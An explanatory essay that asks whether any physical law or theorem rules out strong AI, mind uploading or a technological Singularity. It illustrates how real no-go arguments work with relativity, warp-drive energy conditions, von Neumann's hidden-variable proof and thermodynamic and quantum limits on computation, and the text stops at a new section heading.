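# Does any theory forbid strong AI, mind uploading or a technological Singularity?

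## What is being asked, and what would count as a theory that forbids something?

Strong AI is a machine that matches human general intelligence. Mind uploading means scanning a person's brain and running a copy of their mind on a computer. The technological Singularity is runaway growth in machine intelligence, with each generation of machines designing a more intelligent one. Each has critics who call it impossible, but they mean different things by the word.

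Two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) show that "cannot" can mean very different things. Nothing can travel faster than light, and nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour. A law of nature rules out the first. The second is impossible only because nobody has built a plane that fast, which an engineer with enough money could do. So critics who say that no computer can ever match a human mind need to explain which "cannot" they mean. They may mean that a law of physics forbids it, as relativity forbids faster-than-light signals, or only that nobody has yet shown how to do it.

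### The three technologies

"Strong AI" has two easily confused meanings, and the one that matters most here concerns what a machine can do. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose paper *The Singularity* (2010) shaped much of the later debate, sets the threshold at the intelligence of an average human and measures intelligence entirely by behaviour. Under his definition, a machine that produced the right outputs would qualify even if it had no inner life.

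In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used "strong AI" differently, to mean the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. He did not object to "weak" AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. His famous argument against strong AI in this sense describes a man who doesn't understand Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules. The argument assumes that his answers could be as good as a native speaker's. So even if Searle is right, a machine could still match people at everything they do.

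Mind uploading has three parts, and any one of them can fail even if the others don't. The first is the scan. In one version that Chalmers describes, technicians freeze a brain, work through it layer by layer, and record where the neurons are and how they connect. The second is brain emulation, in which a computer model simulates the brain's internal processes closely enough to approximately reproduce the person's behavior. The third is the survival of the person, which depends on whether the emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same individual. An emulation might tell the dead person's jokes and remember their childhood without settling either question, since, as Chalmers points out, nobody has a "consciousness meter".

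Chalmers also describes two methods of uploading that don't require freezing and slicing the brain. In the gradual method, tiny devices learn to imitate neurons and replace them one at a time. The non-destructive method would need brain imaging far finer than anything in prospect when he wrote. A proof that one kind of scan cannot work would not rule out the other methods.

The Singularity goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". The literal version takes this to infinity, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose human-level machines design computer chips, and each doubling of chip speed takes two years of the designers' own working time. After the first doubling the designers run twice as fast, so the next takes one calendar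 year, then six months, then three. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, so speed would exceed every finite value within that time. Chalmers notes that the doublings cannot go on forever if relativity and quantum mechanics are correct, or even if energy is finite.

In a later reply to commentators, Chalmers defines the moderate version as a rapid rise to superintelligence as each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. By superintelligence he means something at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. A finite number of steps would be enough to reach it, so the objection that defeats the literal version does not apply to the moderate one.

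A working emulation of an ordinary person's brain would itself be strong AI, because it would behave as a person does. A theory that barred every machine from human-level intelligence would therefore bar emulation too, and remove the usual starting point for a Singularity. But engineers might still build strong AI from scratch even if nobody can ever scan a brain. Emulation alone does not lead to a Singularity because, as Chalmers notes, past a certain point emulating a brain better does not make it any cleverer.

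### Possible in what sense?

Philosophers distinguish kinds of possibility by what something must be consistent with. In the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls standard, something is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. It is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of physics. A faster-than-light signal is logically possible, since the idea contains no contradiction, but it is not physically possible. A train travelling at 150 miles an hour, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's *The Epistemology of Modality*, is both. That entry defines physical possibility relative to a given set of laws, which matters because physicists have only their best current theories. A critic can always propose that the brain depends on undiscovered physics, but that proposal needs its own evidence.

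Feasibility also requires that people be able to do the thing with resources and knowledge they could come to have. Travelling from London to New York in an hour is feasible in this sense, although no airline offers it, because spacecraft in low orbit cover the same distance in about twelve minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* gives a solid gold sphere a mile across as an example of something that no law rules out but that in all likelihood will never exist. Making one does not appear feasible, since it would take about 42 billion tonnes of gold, roughly 200,000 times as much as people have ever mined.

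People who defend the possibility of strong AI sometimes overlook this gap. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in The Independent that there is "no physical law precluding particles from being organised" so as to compute better than human brains do. They used this to support a much bigger claim, that there are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved. The first claim doesn't support the second, because there could still be a limit somewhere above the brain's level. It also doesn't show how to find the right arrangement of particles.

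The physicist David Deutsch kept the two questions apart. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argued that artificial general intelligence "must be possible", because a general-purpose computer can emulate any physical object in as much detail as one likes, given enough time and memory. In the same essay he wrote that the field had made no progress whatever in six decades. That second judgement predates today's language models and reads oddly now, but it is consistent with the first. His argument depends on having enough time and memory, and something that physics allows may still require more of both than anyone can provide.

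Likelihood and timing are also separate questions. Chalmers lists disasters, lack of desire and deliberate prevention as "defeaters", things that could stop people or machines from using an ability they have. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but none had been built by then, even though no law of physics prevented it.

### Five grounds for calling something impossible

A tested physical law is one ground for saying that something is impossible. Nobody will ever see a mile-wide sphere of uranium, just as nobody will see one of gold, but for uranium the reason is nuclear physics. Above a certain critical mass, uranium sustains a chain reaction and would blow itself apart long before it reached that size. This conclusion also depends on the uranium being rich in the isotope uranium-235, because a lump of natural uranium metal does not go critical by itself at any size.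 A forbidding theory, then, is a well-tested theory that, together with facts scientists have also checked, implies that something is impossible. To overturn the conclusion about uranium, somebody would have to show that nuclear physics is wrong in a range where experiments have confirmed it, or that the facts are different.

No experiment can refute a theorem, but a theorem applies only where its assumptions hold. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting system can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet some reasonable conditions. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the result as a comparison, lists these conditions: no voter is a dictator, the group follows any unanimous preference, and the group's choice between two options does not depend on a third. Majority voting, for example,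 can produce a circle. If three voters rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. But Arrow's proof assumes that voters may hold any set of rankings. When all their preferences line up along a single left-right scale, such circles do not arise and majority voting works.

Much of the literature on what AI cannot do takes this form. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed such results, usually called no-go theorems when they concern what can physically happen, in *Impossibility Results in AI*. They found that some theorems are too specific, or carry hidden assumptions that limit their use. One entry in their table, a rule about how complex a controller must be, holds "under perfect information and infinite speed". Others, such as Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it, have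 no proof. Brcic and Yampolskiy also assume that intelligent behaviour is computable, meaning that a step-by-step procedure could produce it, so their list is not a case against strong AI.

A conjecture can look just like a theorem to an outsider. Brcic and Yampolskiy count Fermat's Last Theorem among the best-known impossibility results: no two cubes of whole numbers add up to a cube, and the same goes for every higher power. For more than three centuries that was a conjecture, until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. In 1769 Leonhard Euler had made a similar one, which implied that four fifth powers never add up to a fifth power. It had a great mathematician behind it and no known exception for almost two hundred years. Then in 1966 L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin ran a computer search and found

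27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

One counterexample was enough. Before 1966 the two conjectures had looked about equally safe.

Other critics accept that something is possible in principle but argue that it would be too complex or take too many resources. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is a useful comparison. Sixty cities allow about 7 × 10⁷⁹ tours, not far short of common estimates for the number of atoms in the observable universe, and no computer will ever check them one by one. Yet in 2006 a team of mathematicians found a tour through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. Their program ruled out huge groups of tours without checking each one. Checking every tour was indeed impractical, but that was only one method. Showing that no method would work requires a proof, which will have its own assumptions.

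Finally, people call a thing impossible because they cannot imagine how it would work. Many geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which he proposed in 1912, partly because they knew of no force that could push continents through the solid ocean floor. They were right that continents do not move this way, but in the 1960s new evidence showed that the floor itself moves and carries the continents along. A mechanism nobody had thought of, or a working example, overturns this kind of claim. Chalmers sees the same weakness in a common objection to conscious machines. He grants that nobody has any idea how a silicon system could be conscious, but points out that nobody has any idea how a brain could be either, even though brains are conscious.

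### What the doubters concede

People who doubt a Singularity often say outright that they can't prove it won't happen. Readers of Charles Stross's science-fiction novel *Accelerando* kept assuming he believed in one, so in 2011 he wrote an essay called *Three arguments against the singularity*. It opens by conceding, "I can't prove that there isn't going to be a hard take-off singularity". He said he couldn't prove that uploading won't work either. Such a proof would have to show that something highly complex, which nobody had really attempted, was impossible. He even called uploading "not obviously impossible", except to people who hold a crude belief in a mind separate from the body.

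Stross's arguments concern what people will want. Human intelligence came out of human bodies and human evolution, he wrote, and customers who pay for useful machines will not ask for laziness, moods or independent motives. He also argued that uploading would start a religious war and that uploaded people would miss having a body. None of these arguments appeals to a law or a theorem. One reader replied that he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a self-directed AI tomorrow if they could. The objection is fair, since an argument from lack of demand fails as soon as a few capable people disagree. The economist Robin Hanson, in his blog post *Stross on Singularity*, complained that Stross had not made clear whether he disagreed much with the Singularity's supporters.

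The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a similar position in *The Singularity Is Far*. He does not rule out superintelligent machines or uploading, but he thinks human "malice, stupidity, and greed" could wreck civilisation before the technology arrives. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), suggested that a reasonable person could put the probability of human-level AI anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. He argued that going as low as 0.01 would require a deep understanding of how human thought works and how it compares with computing, which he did not believe anyone had yet.

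*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the claim that artificial general intelligence is impossible, not merely distant or difficult. The paper argues against two replies. The first is that brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. The second is that rising benchmark scores show machines gradually acquiring general abilities. Refuting both replies would remove two arguments for strong AI, but showing that strong AI is impossible would still take a separate argument.

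## How does a physical theory rule something out?

An opponent of strong AI would need the kind of argument found in relativity. There, two easily stated premises and a few lines of arithmetic show that nobody can send a signal faster than light.

### A reply that arrives before the question

Suppose engineers on Earth build a transmitter whose signals travel at four times the speed of light. They use it to call a spaceship that left Earth seven years earlier at half the speed of light. By Earth's clocks, the message reaches the ship one year later, 4 light years away, and nothing strange has happened.

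The crew date the same event differently. Special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time, converts one set of dates into the other with the Lorentz transformation:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here t and x are the time and distance of an event as measured from Earth, v is the ship's speed, and t′ is the time of the event in the ship's frame, meaning by clocks that move along with the ship. Both sets of clocks read zero when Earth sends the message. With years and light years as the units, c equals 1. The message arrives at t = 1 and x = 4, so

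t′ = (1 − 0.5 × 4) / √(1 − 0.25) = −1 / 0.866 = −1.15 years.

In the ship's frame, the message arrives 1.15 years before Earth sends it. The formula already allows for the time light takes to travel, so this order is not an illusion caused by that delay.

The order of sending and arrival can reverse because of the term vx/c² in t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where v is the ship's speed. A signal with speed u covers a distance x = ut, so t′ is negative when uv is greater than c², and the signal arrives before it leaves as measured from the ship. For a signal at 4c, this happens for any ship moving in the same direction at more than a quarter of the speed of light. If the signal goes no faster than light, the order is never reversed for a ship slower than light, so radio messages arrive after they leave for every observer.

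So far the two sides disagree only about dates. A problem arises when the crew reply at once, using the same model of transmitter, at 4c in their own frame. In that frame Earth is 3.46 light years away and receding at 0.5c. The reply gains on Earth at 3.5c and takes 0.99 years, so it arrives 0.165 years before Earth sent the original message. Earth's clocks run at 0.866 times the rate of the crew's, so by those clocks the engineers receive the reply 1/7 of a year, or about 52 days, before they send the message.

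Someone who received an answer before asking the question could then decide not to ask it. In 1970 Gregory Benford, D. L. Book and W. A. Newcomb described this paradox as an agreement between two people, A and B. A will send a message at three o'clock unless one has arrived at one o'clock, and B will answer A's message with one that arrives at one o'clock. The exchange then takes place if and only if it does not take place, which is a contradiction.

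One premise of the argument is that the same laws hold in every inertial frame, meaning for every observer in steady, unaccelerated motion. That is why the crew can have a transmitter that works at 4c in their own frame. If Earth's frame were special and all such signals moved at 4c in that frame, whoever sent them, the reply would take a year to reach Earth and arrive two years after the question was sent, with no paradox. The other premise is that no effect comes before its cause. Einstein discussed signals into the past in 1907 and saw no logical contradiction in them, but he thought they clashed so completely with all experience that this was enough to prove them impossible. The ban on faster-than-light signals therefore depends on the evidence for both premises.

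The argument from signals applies both to rockets and to hypothetical particles that have always moved faster than light. Another common argument, that an object's energy grows without bound as it approaches the speed of light, applies only to the rockets. The argument from signals also explains why physicists were relieved to find that entangled particles, whose measured properties stay correlated over any distance, can't be used to send messages. The experimenter can't choose the outcomes, and the quantum no-cloning theorem blocks one way around that.

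### The evidence, and what a better theory would have to keep

Physicists have tested the first premise very precisely. In 2015 Moritz Nagel and colleagues published a year of measurements on microwaves circulating in two sapphire crystals, set at right angles on a turntable. If the laws of electromagnetism had a preferred direction, the two frequencies would have drifted apart as the table turned. The frequencies agreed to about one part in 10¹⁸. In 2014 a team at Darmstadt tested the square root in the Lorentz transformation, using lithium ions moving at 34% of the speed of light as clocks. The ions ran slow by the predicted factor to within 2.3 parts in a billion.

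Physicists routinely observe the speed limit at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, where protons carry about 7,000 times their rest energy. By Newton's formula, that much energy would push them to about 120 times the speed of light, but they travel roughly 3 metres per second slower than light. The same limit applies to gravity. In 2017, gravitational waves and gamma rays from two colliding neutron stars reached Earth 1.7 seconds apart after travelling for about 130 million years, so their speeds match to within a few parts in 10¹⁵. A 2011 report of neutrinos travelling faster than light was the result of faulty equipment.

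Relativity may still turn out to be an approximation, as Newton's mechanics did, but any replacement must give the same numbers as relativity in the conditions these experiments tested. Einstein's theory likewise matched Newton's where Newton's had worked. At the Earth's orbital speed, 30 kilometres per second, the square root differs from 1 by five parts in a billion, so astronomers went on using Newton's equations for most purposes.

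Newton's laws contain no speed limit, but their two centuries of success with planets and cannonballs were no evidence about objects near the speed of light, because nobody had tested any. Relativity could likewise fail somewhere untested, perhaps near the Planck length of about 10⁻³⁵ metres, where physicists expect quantum effects to change how gravity works. A faster-than-light transmitter would need some new phenomenon that picks out a special frame of reference yet left no trace in the experiments with sapphire crystals or lithium ions. Nobody can prove that no such phenomenon exists, but the tests do establish that light, ordinary matter and the known forces will not provide one.

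### What general relativity forbids, and what it allows

General relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, describes how matter and energy curve space and time. It keeps the speed limit in a weaker form. As the physicist Miguel Alcubierre put it in *The warp drive* (1994), nothing can travel *locally* faster than light, which means that no object can outrun a light ray right beside it. Two distant galaxies can still move apart faster than light because the space between them expands.

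General relativity also forbids mass and energy from vanishing. Einstein's equations set a measure of spacetime curvature equal to a measure of the energy, momentum and stress of matter. The curvature side obeys a mathematical identity whatever the shape of spacetime, so the matter side must obey it too. This means that the energy in any small region can change only by what crosses the region's boundary. The question of how long the Earth would go on orbiting if the Sun suddenly disappeared therefore has no answer in general relativity, because the equations have no solution in which the Sun disappears. Its mass would have to travel outwards in some form. For the same reason, a time traveller can't vanish from a room as they do in films. This prohibition needs no assumption about what kinds of matter exist.

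In 1949 the logician Kurt Gödel found an exact solution of Einstein's equations that allows travel into the past. *Closed Timelike Curves, Singularities and Causality* (Luminet, 2021) describes it as an infinite, rotating universe that is filled with a uniform fluid and does not expand. Every observer in it seems to be at the centre of the rotation. Far enough out, the rotation tilts the paths of light so much that a traveller who never outruns light locally can return to the moment of departure. Physicists call the traveller's path a closed timelike curve.

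Observations rule out Gödel's universe as a description of ours, although general relativity allows it. Our universe expands, which Gödel's does not, and astronomers have found no sign of the rotation his solution requires. *100 years of mathematical cosmology* (2022) adds that the solution needs the cosmological constant, a term in Einstein's equations, to be negative, but its measured value is positive.

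Wormholes, which are tunnels between distant places, might let somebody build a time machine. Carl Sagan asked the physicist Kip Thorne for a plausible way to travel between the stars for his novel *Contact*. In 1988 Thorne and his collaborators described how a wormhole could do this and could also carry people into the past. In Luminet's account, one mouth of the wormhole stays on Earth while a spaceship takes the other on a round trip at close to the speed of light. The trip lasts ten thousand years on Earth but only days or weeks on board. Seen through the tunnel, clocks at the two mouths stay synchronized. Somebody who enters the returned mouth therefore comes out of the mouth that stayed behind only weeks after the ship left, almost ten thousand years earlier.

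Alcubierre's warp drive needs no tunnel. Space contracts in front of a bubble and expands behind it, and the ship sits inside. He specified the geometry with a formula for the separation ds between neighbouring events, in units where c = 1:

ds² = −dt² + (dx − v f dt)² + dy² + dz²

The function f is 1 inside the bubble and falls to 0 outside, and v is the bubble's speed, which can take any value. Light follows paths with ds² = 0, and matter follows paths with ds² < 0. A ship at rest in the bubble moves by dx = v dt, so the bracket is zero and ds² = −dt². The path is therefore permitted for any v, and the ship's clock runs at the same rate as clocks at home. In a bubble moving at 4c, light shone forwards moves at 5c, so the ship never overtakes it.

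Alcubierre worked out that a trip over a distance D takes about 2√(D/a), where the bubble accelerates at a for the first half of the trip and decelerates at the same rate for the second. For a star 4 light years away and an acceleration of 16 light years per year per year, the trip takes one year, so its average speed is four times that of light, the same as the forbidden signal's. His own spacetime contains no closed timelike curves, but he suspected that a variant of it would. *Warp Drives and Closed Timelike Curves* (2023) confirmed this by joining two warp drives into an explicit loop that returns a freely falling traveller to the past. In *Looping back to the past through free fall*, Sajeendran and Ralph (2024) gave another example, in which a free particle enters the loop from flat space and leaves it again. They say it is questionable whether their geometry could physically exist.

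### The extra premises behind a ban

The price of Alcubierre's drive comes out when Einstein's equations are run backwards, from the geometry to the matter it needs. Observers drifting freely through the bubble wall would measure an energy density of

−(v²/32π) × (ρ²/r²) × (df/dr)²

where r is the distance from the centre of the bubble and ρ the distance from the line of travel. Everything after the minus sign is a square or a ratio of squares. The result can't be positive, whatever the speed.

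To rule out the Alcubierre drive, a physicist has to add an assumption about matter that Einstein's equations do not imply, usually one of the energy conditions. The weak energy condition requires every observer to measure an energy density of zero or more. The null energy condition is less strict, requiring roughly that the energy density along any light ray is not negative, and anything that violates it also violates the weak condition. At least one energy condition is false as a general law, because the accelerating expansion of the universe violates the strong energy condition, which in effect requires gravity to attract. Alcubierre pointed to the Casimir effect, in which two metal plates placed very close together alter the vacuum between them so that it acts as if its energy were negative. Steve Lamoreaux confirmed the effect experimentally in 1997.

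Quantum theory does at least ration negative energy. Lawrence Ford and Thomas Roman derived limits on it called quantum inequalities, which Roman, in *Some Thoughts on Energy Conditions and Wormholes*, describes as bounds on its magnitude and duration. For the simplest kind of field in flat space, the energy density that an observer measures, averaged over a time τ, cannot fall below

−3ħ / (32π²c³τ⁴)

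where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Doubling the time cuts the allowance by a factor of sixteen. Over a nanosecond it is about 4 × 10⁻²⁶ joules per cubic metre.

In *The unphysical nature of "Warp Drive"* (1997), Pfenning and Ford applied this limit to Alcubierre's bubble. At the speed of light, the bubble wall can be no more than about a hundred Planck lengths thick. The thinner the wall, the more negative energy the bubble needs. With a wall this thin, a bubble 100 metres in radius would need negative energy equivalent to 3 × 10²⁰ times the mass of the Milky Way, about ten orders of magnitude more than the mass of the visible universe. A wall a metre thick would reduce this to a fraction of the Sun's mass, but the quantum inequality forbids such a wall.

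That number isn't decisive, because it depends on the design and on an inequality proved for flat space. Pfenning and Ford applied the inequality over times short enough for curved space to look flat, which they set at a tenth of the scale on which the curvature matters. The inequality also does not cover empty space between metal plates, where negative energy can last as long as the plates do. Later designs lowered the figure considerably, as Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron (2026) note in *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes*.

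Stephen Hawking proposed a more general ban in 1992. *Visualization of the Gödel universe* (2013) quotes his chronology protection conjecture as "The laws of physics do not allow the appearance of closed time-like curves." *Optical time travel* (2026) explains his reasoning. A time machine requires light rays that close on themselves or come arbitrarily close to doing so. The energy of such a ray grows with each circuit or, in exceptional cases, stays the same. The machine would therefore amplify the small quantum fluctuations present even in empty space, and their energy should build up until it destroys the machine before anyone can use it.

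The argument is attractive and has some support. *Quasi-bound States of Scalar field inside the Dyonic Kerr-Sen Black Hole* (2026) calculated that disturbances grow in the region of closed timelike curves inside one family of rotating black holes. This growth is expected to destroy the region, but that has not yet been shown. *Optical time travel* proposes a laboratory test with light, which would check the amplifier part of the reasoning but not the behaviour of spacetime itself.

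Chronology protection is still a conjecture. Hawking treats matter as quantum and spacetime as classical, an approximation physicists use because they lack a full theory of quantum gravity, and Luminet concludes that the protecting mechanism is still unknown. *Metric–affine gravity with dynamical chronology protection* (2026) argues that, since general relativity has exact solutions with closed timelike curves, any effect of chronology protection on ordinary gravity would have to be a departure from general relativity. A physicist who uses the conjecture to rule out time machines is therefore assuming that a better theory will support it, whereas one who uses relativity to rule out faster-than-light radio relies on a theory that has passed its tests.

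Igor Novikov made a rival proposal that travel into the past might happen so long as it changes nothing, and that every paradoxical trip has probability zero. Luminet finds this ad hoc. But if Novikov were right, closed timelike curves could exist without contradiction, and the premise that no effect comes before its cause would not always hold.

### Warp drives since 2024

Recent work has tried to design warp drives that don't need negative energy, mostly by giving up on faster-than-light travel. Bobrick and Martire (2021), in *Introducing Physical Warp Drives*, argued that any warp drive is a shell of material coasting at some speed, and that it needs propulsion like anything else. Fuchs, Helmerich and colleagues (2024), in *Constant Velocity Physical Warp Drive Solution*, then reported a drive that satisfies all the energy conditions by using a heavy shell of ordinary matter. Even if it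 works, it travels slower than light, so it doesn't get around the speed limit.

Researchers disagree about whether it works. Barzegar and colleagues, who list 37 errors in the warp-drive literature, argue that this construction does not solve Einstein's equations. They calculate that the pressure at the inner edge of the shell is negative, whereas Fuchs and colleagues had assumed it was positive. But their calculation assumes that clocks inside the shell run at the same rate as clocks far away. Idrissov (2026), in *Exact radial stability threshold for a Minkowski-Schwarzschild thin shell*, finds that the inside clocks run slow for a simpler shell, so the objection is not yet conclusive.

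Idrissov's shell is the simplest slower-than-light warp drive, a thin hollow sphere of ordinary matter with flat space inside. If its radius is less than 2.37 GM/c², where M is its mass, it must be unstable when squeezed or stretched evenly. For a shell with the mass of the Earth, that radius is about a centimetre, so a shell of any useful size is well above the limit. Uneven dents are a more serious problem, because earlier calculations that Idrissov cites found that they grow in every case sampled. Those calculations treat the wall as a fluid, so a shell with some rigidity might resist the dents. A moving shell of this kind is the same as a stationary one seen by a moving observer, so it has no engine in any ordinary sense.

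For designs closer to Alcubierre's, the results have been worse. *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* (Le, 2026) used computer arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds to show that four of them violate the null energy condition in their walls. In one of the four, from *A warp drive with predominantly positive invariant energy density* (2025), the observers theorists usually consider miss about 73% of the places where someone moving differently would measure negative energy, so the design looks better to them than it is.

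Warp bubbles face difficulties besides energy. Buchert and Frackowiak (2026), in *Novel Realizations of Warp Drive Spacetimes as Solutions of General Relativity*, point out that Alcubierre fixed the shape of his bubble by hand, so it cannot change in his model. When they let the shape evolve freely, the bubble became unstable. Barzegar and colleagues also cite an older result that the crew of a faster-than-light bubble could not create or steer it on demand, because no signal from inside could reach the front wall.

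Some loopholes remain, though none looks like a workable spacecraft design. The theorem that Alcubierre-type drives must violate the null energy condition assumes that space becomes flat far from the bubble. Barzegar and colleagues note that the violation might be avoidable in a closed universe, where space does not flatten out in this way. Le mentions the physicist Huey's proposal for a faster-than-light drive made of thin membranes, whose matter would satisfy the weak energy condition. Neither the theorem nor Le's own tests cover this proposal.

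### How a no-go theorem fails

A no-go theorem shows that something contradicts a set of assumptions about a defined class, such as a class of theories or of spacetimes. Well-known theorems rarely contain mistakes in the derivation. Far more often, somebody finds an interesting case that does not meet one of the assumptions. For instance, Ken Olum proved that faster-than-light travel requires negative energy, given a particular definition of such travel and a technical condition on spacetime. Le reports an argument that this condition fails for Alcubierre's drive. The drive does need negative energy, but this does not follow from Olum's theorem.

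Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists hoped that each particle also carried hidden variables, extra facts that fixed every result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what many mistook for a proof that no theory with hidden variables could agree with quantum mechanics.

An electron's spin is enough to show how the proof works. Measured along any direction, spin gives one of two results, +1 or −1. Call the spin along one axis A, the spin along an axis at right angles to it B, and the spin along the diagonal between them C. In quantum mechanics the averages over many electrons satisfy

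average of C = (average of A + average of B) / √2.

Von Neumann assumed that the same rule holds in a hidden-variable theory, even for electrons with identical hidden variables. For such electrons, every measurement of A gives the same result, so the average of A is that result, and the same goes for B and C. A and B are each +1 or −1, so by the rule C must be √2, 0 or −√2. But measuring C only ever gives +1 or −1. This contradiction means that hidden variables are impossible under von Neumann's assumptions.

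In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them so that the predictions match those of quantum mechanics. This counterexample proves that there is a mistake in the argument that such theories are impossible, but doesn't identify it.

In a 1966 paper, John Bell identified the fault in the proof. The rule for sums holds for quantum averages, but von Neumann had also applied it to individual electrons, where nothing requires it. Measuring A, B and C takes three different settings of the magnet, and no electron goes through all three at once, so the result it would give in one setting need not be a sum, scaled or not, of the results it would give in the other two. The philosopher Grete Hermann had made much the same criticism in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed. Von Neumann also has defenders. Jeffrey Bub argued in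 2010 that von Neumann had meant only to exclude hidden variables that keep the mathematical structure of quantum mechanics. On that reading, the proof stands and its readers claimed too much for it.

In 1964 Bell published a better theorem of his own. He assumed that a measurement in one place cannot influence a result far away, and that experimenters choose their settings independently of the hidden variables. In the version that laboratories test, these assumptions imply that a certain combination of correlations between distant particles cannot exceed 2, while quantum mechanics allows up to 2.83. In 2015 a team in Delft measured 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20, on electrons 1.3 kilometres apart. So at least one of Bell's assumptions is false. Bohm's theory drops the first. It allows a measurement to affect a distant particle instantly, but nobody can use this to send a message because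 nobody can control the hidden positions.

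## What limits do physical laws set on computation?

Every computer, including a brain, uses energy, takes up space and passes signals between its parts. Physics limits all three, so there are things no thinking machine could do. These limits are a problem for strong AI only if they are close to what a human brain already does.

### The cost of erasing a bit

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that this must release an amount of heat of at least

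kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At body temperature this comes to 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, about a fifth of the energy of a typical hydrogen bond.

Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, bases Landauer's limit on the fact that the laws of motion never merge two different states of an isolated system into one. Erasure does merge two states of the memory, so the difference between them must end up somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules. That adds k ln 2 to the entropy, or disorder, of the surroundings. Critics have objected that this is only the second law of thermodynamics in another form, and Bennett largely agrees. This strengthens the case for the limit, because beating it would also break the second law.

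Nobody tested the principle for about five decades, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025). In the first successful test, physicists used lasers to hold a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre wide in one of two neighbouring traps, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they moved the bead to the same trap wherever it had started. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) reports that the average heat approached Landauer's value as the erasure became slower. Results for tiny magnets also agreed with the principle to within two standard deviations, according to Hong (2014) in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*.

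The limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can avoid most erasing. Adding x to y, for example, erases no information, because subtracting x restores the old value of y. Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run entirely in reversible steps like this if it keeps a copy of its input. The heat per step then falls towards zero as the machine runs more slowly.

Correcting errors still produces some disorder, because the machine has to discard the record of each mistake. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) calculate that an error rate of ε per step adds about ε log(1/ε) bits of disorder per step. The total therefore grows with the length of the computation, but even if one step in a hundred goes wrong, errors add less than a tenth of a bit per step.

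### Speed, memory and distance

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that energy limits how fast a quantum system can change. If its average energy is E above the lowest possible value, it needs a time of at least

t = h / 4E

to reach a state that a measurement can distinguish perfectly from the first one. Here h is Planck's constant. *Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short proof. Let S be the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t, which is 1 for identical states and 0 for perfectly distinguishable ones. Each energy level Eₙ contributes to S a wave that turns through an angle x = Eₙt/ħ, where ħ is h/2π. For every x of zero or more,

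cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

Averaging this over the energy levels gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

where Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of S. When the two states are perfectly distinguishable, both parts are zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1. One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10³³ such changes a second.

Treating this as a limit on operations per second, as physicists often do, requires an extra assumption. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum system that carries out any number of logical steps while passing through only about three perfectly distinguishable states. It spreads the computation over many successive steps at once, so each step hardly changes the overall state. The simplest version needs an extra quantum bit for every step, so longer computations take up more room. Jordan concludes that energy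 alone does not limit computing speed, and that a limit also requires assumptions about how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals travel.

Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on information in 1981. A system that fits inside a sphere of radius R and has total energy E, including the energy of its mass, can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits.

The Bekenstein bound on the information in a human brain is about 2 × 10⁴² bits. If the bound is right, even a complete description of a brain down to its quantum state would be finite. Bekenstein argued that if a box held more information than the bound allows, lowering it into a black hole could reduce the total entropy of the universe, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

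Whether the Bekenstein bound holds depends on how one defines the system, its size, its energy and its entropy. Page (2018), in *The Bekenstein Bound*, lists counterexamples for many of these definitions. With the negative energy of the Casimir effect, the formula would set a negative limit on information. Horacio Casini proved a version in 2008 using new definitions. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) describes Casini's version as widely accepted but says it does not perfectly capture Bekenstein's idea of a limit set by size and energy. The dispute hardly matters for brains or computers. In one of Page's counterexamples, the bound fails only when 2πRE/ħc is below about 0.0001, and for a brain that quantity is around 10⁴².

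The speed of light sets the remaining limit, since a signal needs at least a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres. Brains are far from this limit. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, and light travels about 350 kilometres in the time such a signal takes to cross a head.

### A kilogram of computer

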